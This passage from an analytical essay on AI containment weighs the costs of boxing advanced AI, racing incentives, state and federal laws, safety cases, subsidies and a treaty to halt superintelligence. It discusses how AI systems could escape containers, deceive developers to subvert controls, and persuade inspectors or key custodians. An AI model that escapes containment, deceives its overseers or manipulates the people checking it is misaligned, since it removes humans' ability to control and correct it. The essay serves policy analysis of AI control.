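The most serious objection is that containment protects less well as systems become more capable. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Yudkowsky has pointed out that an AI that surpasses people may think of plans that weaker systems could not, so a container that held those systems may not hold it.

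The layering example shows how quickly this could happen. A more capable system is likely to be better at defeating every layer at once:

| Each layer fails | All three fail, if independent | With the 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 74.3% |

Even the last column is optimistic, because a more capable system would probably also find more shared causes.

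Babcock and colleagues largely accept this. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, they doubt that light containment could hold a superintelligence, and they see no reason to think that existing sandboxes and virtual machines could withstand anything smarter than a person. They also expect light measures to be too weak once researchers are working on AGIs that can demonstrably improve themselves. They defend using these measures only before that point.

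The length of that period matters a great deal because, if capability increases gradually, developers can learn from each failure and strengthen their containers before the next system arrives. They may never get that chance if a system improves itself very rapidly. Some alignment researchers think containers hardly matter even with gradual progress, because people who have built an unfriendly AGI have probably already lost. They would rather put the effort into building an AGI that needs no container. Others reply that even an AGI built to be safe without a container would need testing in one first.

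As a rough illustration, suppose 20% of the total danger comes from systems that a light or medium container can usually hold, and good containers remove 90% of that part, or 18% of the total. If developers respond by racing faster, and this cancels a quarter to a third of the gain as in Gan's model, the reduction is 12% to 13.5%. That would be a large reduction for an overhead of 10% or 20%. But if only 2% of the danger comes from such systems, the reduction is less than 2%, and a little extra carelessness about superintelligence could easily cancel it.

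## Rules and agreements that could make heavier containment affordable

If most of the danger comes from superintelligence, light and medium containers remove little of it, and developers would need heavier ones. Competition discourages developers from paying for these, but only while rivals can skip them. Laws, subsidies and treaties could change that. How much they help depends on how many rivals they cover and which containers they require.

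### What changes when rivals pay too

If a developer has 26 weeks of work left and a seven-week lead over an uncontained rival, containment can make that work take at most 1.27 times as long before the rival overtakes it. If a rule binds that rival too, the developer only has to stay ahead of those outside the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a treaty proposal from MIRI's governance team, roughly estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years if China paused too.

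The same formula as before then gives these limits:

| Who must use containment | Lead over the nearest developer who need not | Highest overhead on all the work | Work it can contain at 10 times the time | Work it can contain at 20,000 times the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 7 weeks | 1.27 | 5.4 days | 3.5 minutes |
| All US companies | 6 months | 2 | 20 days | 13 minutes |
| All US and Chinese companies | 2 years | 5 | 81 days | 52 minutes |
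| Everyone | no such developer | no limit | all of it | all of it |

A wider rule makes medium containment much more practical. If it covered the United States, a developer could do nearly three weeks of work at a tenfold overhead and stay ahead, or almost twelve weeks if it covered China too. That is probably enough for the first tests of a new model, and perhaps for the last stage of its training. A wider rule does almost nothing to make encryption practical unless it covers everyone.

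Even if every developer had to follow the same rules, encrypted training would be just as expensive, and a system limited to a few bits of output would be no more useful. Competition may be the main obstacle to measures that mostly slow development, such as working in a sealed site, but it isn't the main obstacle to encryption or strict output limits. A law requiring these for every frontier model would in practice ban such models.

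A common rule also affects rivals unequally. With a tenfold overhead on everything, the leader would take 260 weeks and a rival seven weeks behind would take 330, so the gap would grow from seven weeks to seventy. The rival would have good reason to oppose the rule and even more reason to cheat, since without containment it would finish in 33 weeks, more than four years before the leader. Heavier containment therefore requires more reliable enforcement. With an overhead of 1.2, the leader would finish in just over 31 weeks, still ahead of a rival that cheated.

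### When rivals would rather wait

Enforcement matters less if each side prefers to hold back whenever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it expects cooperation and to defect if it expects defection, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

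In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what the two countries want. If extinction is worth 0 and a safe victory is worth 1, then rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5 to the country, and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of that shared outcome. Waiting is therefore better if the shared outcome is worth more than about 56% as much as a safe victory.

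Even fairly hostile countries could easily meet that condition, but only if both believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that a country that doesn't may rush whatever the other does. Containment could cause the same problem. A government that trusted its own container might put the risk of rushing at 5% instead of 50%. Rushing would then be worth 0.95 to it, more than waiting could ever be.

In a stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to defect has a reason to defect first, and the rival can reason the same way. Carlsmith therefore recommends signaling a credible willingness to cooperate. This costs much less than building an enforcement system, but it will not persuade a country determined to cheat.

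### Fewer rivals and longer leads

In the 2013 race model, merging teams or reducing the enmity between them usually lowers the risk. A single joint project would have no competitors to race, so it could use any containment it could pay for.

Scher and colleagues don't want a joint project yet because they think no institution knows how to align a superintelligence, but they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose. Sharing profits is a milder way to reduce enmity. It should help if companies mainly want money, but not if governments fear each other's armies.

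Export controls lengthen a country's lead by slowing its rivals. In November 2026, members of both US parties were trying to use a defense bill to limit chip sales to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. If such limits doubled the American lead from six months to a year, American developers under a common rule could accept an overhead of three instead of two. But export controls don't require anyone to use the extra time for containment, and they may increase the hostility that makes racing attractive.

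### What the laws require

Lawmakers can also make it more expensive to skip containment. Illinois's law, SB 315, uses the same template as California's and New York's but goes further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed it on July 7, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, though some duties start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

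From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large developer is one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, and two directly concern containment. One is keeping unreleased model weights from being copied or altered without permission. The other is managing catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the list does not require a sandbox, an air gap or any other container, so the developer decides what to use.

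The act does make a developer's promises enforceable. If a company promises a sealed site in its framework and doesn't use one, the state can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Containing 2% of a $100 million training run at a tenfold overhead adds $18 million, so a developer that cared only about money would rather pay the fine. It could also avoid the fine by promising less. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the Illinois act would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

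Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the developer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write themselves. An audit should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it uses a container. But the auditor mainly checks compliance with the act, and a company with a weak container can comply fully.

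Near misses may also go unreported, although regulators need reports of them to learn which containers fail. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but an escape that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified.

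New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires frameworks covering the same ten matters. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Latham & Watkins note that neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the Illinois audit.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 200 times the largest single fine in Illinois. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to requiring containment, since its security measures cover models that might copy out their own weights. But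 the AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market, and containment matters most during the tests before a release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, has a similar gap. Its risk process applies to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices align with the law, so the rules may so far have led the company to document its practices more than to change them.

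### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. They also agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

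That clause is close to a definition of containment, and the accord applies it during training as well as after release. But the clause sets a goal without naming a measure, so a company that used only a light sandbox could honestly claim to be following the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that the companies signed voluntarily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method.

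Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarizes:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.
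- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for using AI agents securely, with several layers of protection.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would create grounds for suing the developers and operators of agents that hack other people's systems.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

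The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to a containment standard, though it concerns the organizations that use agents. The FRONTIER Act would apply to a dangerous system still in the laboratory, but the Secretary would have to recognize an imminent danger before the system did harm. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue, but the two liability bills would give developers a financial reason to contain their agents. Lawsuits work only after an accident that somebody survives, so they suit agents that hack better than superintelligence.

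None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump remains president. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, but her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, as Lau and colleagues recount. The original would have overridden some state laws, while her version would let stricter ones survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A weak national rule that replaced stricter state ones could set containment back. A Utah legislator objected to a three-year override for a similar reason, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

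### Safety cases

Safety cases are a compromise between rules that name a particular container, which will soon be out of date, and rules that leave the choice to developers, which may achieve nothing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and OpenAI's proposal for frontier reinforcement-learning runs extend the idea to AI development, including training.

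A safety case for a training run might work like this:

1. The developer claims that the run can't cause serious harm outside its container.
2. It gives a reason, for example that the model is too weak to escape, that the container would hold a much stronger one, or that monitors would stop an escape in time.
3. It provides evidence, such as capability tests and the results of hired attackers' attempts to break out.
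4. An outside reviewer looks for gaps, and the run starts only if the reviewer is satisfied.

A developer could then justify a sandbox for a weak model but would need much heavier containment for a stronger, more dangerous one. Developers would also have a reason to invent cheaper containers, because these would be acceptable as soon as somebody could show that they worked.

Carlsmith thinks AI developers should make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that proceeding without a neutral party's approval should be illegal. This would be far stricter than any of the American state laws. Hired attackers can show that a container holds against people, but not that it holds against something much more capable. A strict reviewer would therefore have to reject every safety case for a superintelligence, and the rule would amount to a ban until somebody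 found a container guaranteed to hold. A lenient reviewer would approve cases that only sounded convincing, and the developer might have used an AI to write them.

### Lowering the price

Governments could pay for containment instead of requiring it. Covering the $18 million in the earlier example for five developers would take $90 million, which a large country could easily afford. Encrypting the last 1% of their training runs at TurboFHE's overhead would take about $100 billion. So subsidies look practical for medium containment but not for encryption. They also can't recover the weeks that a team spends carrying files across an air gap.

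Subsidies for containment might also end up paying for faster development. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired. Subsidizing a competitor that is much more worried about safety than the others usually helps too, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more worried often makes matters worse. A government that can't tell how worried a company really is should therefore pay for containment directly, for example by reimbursing its computing bill, rather than give the company money or chips to use as it likes. Even then, the company may spend some of the money it saves on racing its competitors.

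Shared software avoids part of that problem. If a well-verified container cost $200 million to build, five developers each building their own would spend $1 billion. A public project could build one for $200 million and give it away. Governments could also fund the search for a cheaper cryptographic box. But a flaw in shared software would open every developer's container at once, so developers would still need some layers of their own.

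### An agreement to stop

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop developers from building superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. They mention a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Their proposal describes how a coalition led by the United States and China could implement such a prohibition.

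The agreement sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The agreement would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The Illinois act covers only models that took more than 10²⁶, a hundred times the agreement's threshold for prohibition.

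To check compliance, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips by following supply chains, requiring owners to report their chips, watching for unusual power use, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but take two years to reach the prohibited level. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to tell whether someone was training a new model or only running an existing one.

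The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let developers build more capable systems without exceeding a fixed limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without any monitoring. A single invention can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Most other rules that use computing as a measure of danger, including the American state laws, face the same problem.

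The treaty doesn't require heavy containment, since it is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI in the first place. But its inspectors and monitored facilities would provide much of what a worldwide containment rule needs. Its conditions for restarting development could also include proven containment, though Scher and colleagues put more weight on years of success in alignment research. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the full agreement, and suggest working toward it in stages, starting with transparency.

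### States that refuse and projects that hide

A treaty has to deal with countries that won't join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country would refuse if its leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them too. It notes that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them on its enemies. If a country refused anyway, the others could threaten it and ultimately use force, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear program in June 2025.

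The North Korean example is only partly reassuring, because North Korea did build nuclear weapons. Those weapons kill people when somebody uses them, but a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as somebody builds and runs it. The reply also depends on leaders believing that building a superintelligence would be suicide. Yet according to the same page, a leader who expected a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death might take the gamble. Leaders who trusted a heavy container could easily see the odds that way.

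A government might also evade an agreement by secretly running a large data centre, though its power use would make it hard to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how well their measures would work. Their treaty also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that abandoned it could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and their supply chain might add a decade or more of warning, but it would end most of the uses of AI that the treaty tries to preserve.

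Checking for containment is harder in some ways than checking for large training runs. An inspector can see that a site has no network cable, but an operator could connect one after the inspector leaves. The inspector would also have to confirm that the logs were accurate and the tripwires worked, which requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Stationing inspectors at the site permanently would solve the problem of later connections but weaken security somewhat, because each inspector would be another person the system might persuade.

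### Who controls a contained superintelligence

The better a heavy container works, the more power it gives to whoever decides what to ask the AI. A company or government with the only useful superintelligence could request weapons, propaganda or investment advice, and nobody else could check. Mergers, joint projects and leads over competitors make containment more practical partly by leaving fewer people in control. Carlsmith worries more about this centralization, and about giving ground to authoritarian governments, than about most other drawbacks of international restraint.

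Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if one company develops a superintelligence that does what its owners want, between one and ten people might control it. They accept that chip tracking and surveillance of researchers could also serve an authoritarian government, and propose as safeguards narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is fair for a ban, which leaves nobody with a superintelligence, but less convincing for a rule that lets one approved project build one in a container.

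Such a project could divide control among several parties. With encryption or multi-party computation, five custodians might each hold part of a key, and any three could read an answer together. If each custodian independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The project could also continue if two custodians lost their parts or refused to cooperate. The parties could also share decisions without encryption by requiring several signatures before anyone at a sealed site questions the system.

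But custodians are rarely independent of one another. Five people in one country answer to the same government, and five countries might include three allies. If the custodians all read the system's answers, it could persuade them all with a single argument. Somebody also has to choose the custodians, and people with no custodian of their own would have to trust a small group instead of a single owner. If the United States and China each had a veto, neither could use the system against the other, but either could block an answer that the rest of the world needed.

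Sharing the keys also controls only who can see an answer. Once three custodians have read the design for a new weapon, each of them knows it and no longer needs the other two parts of the key.
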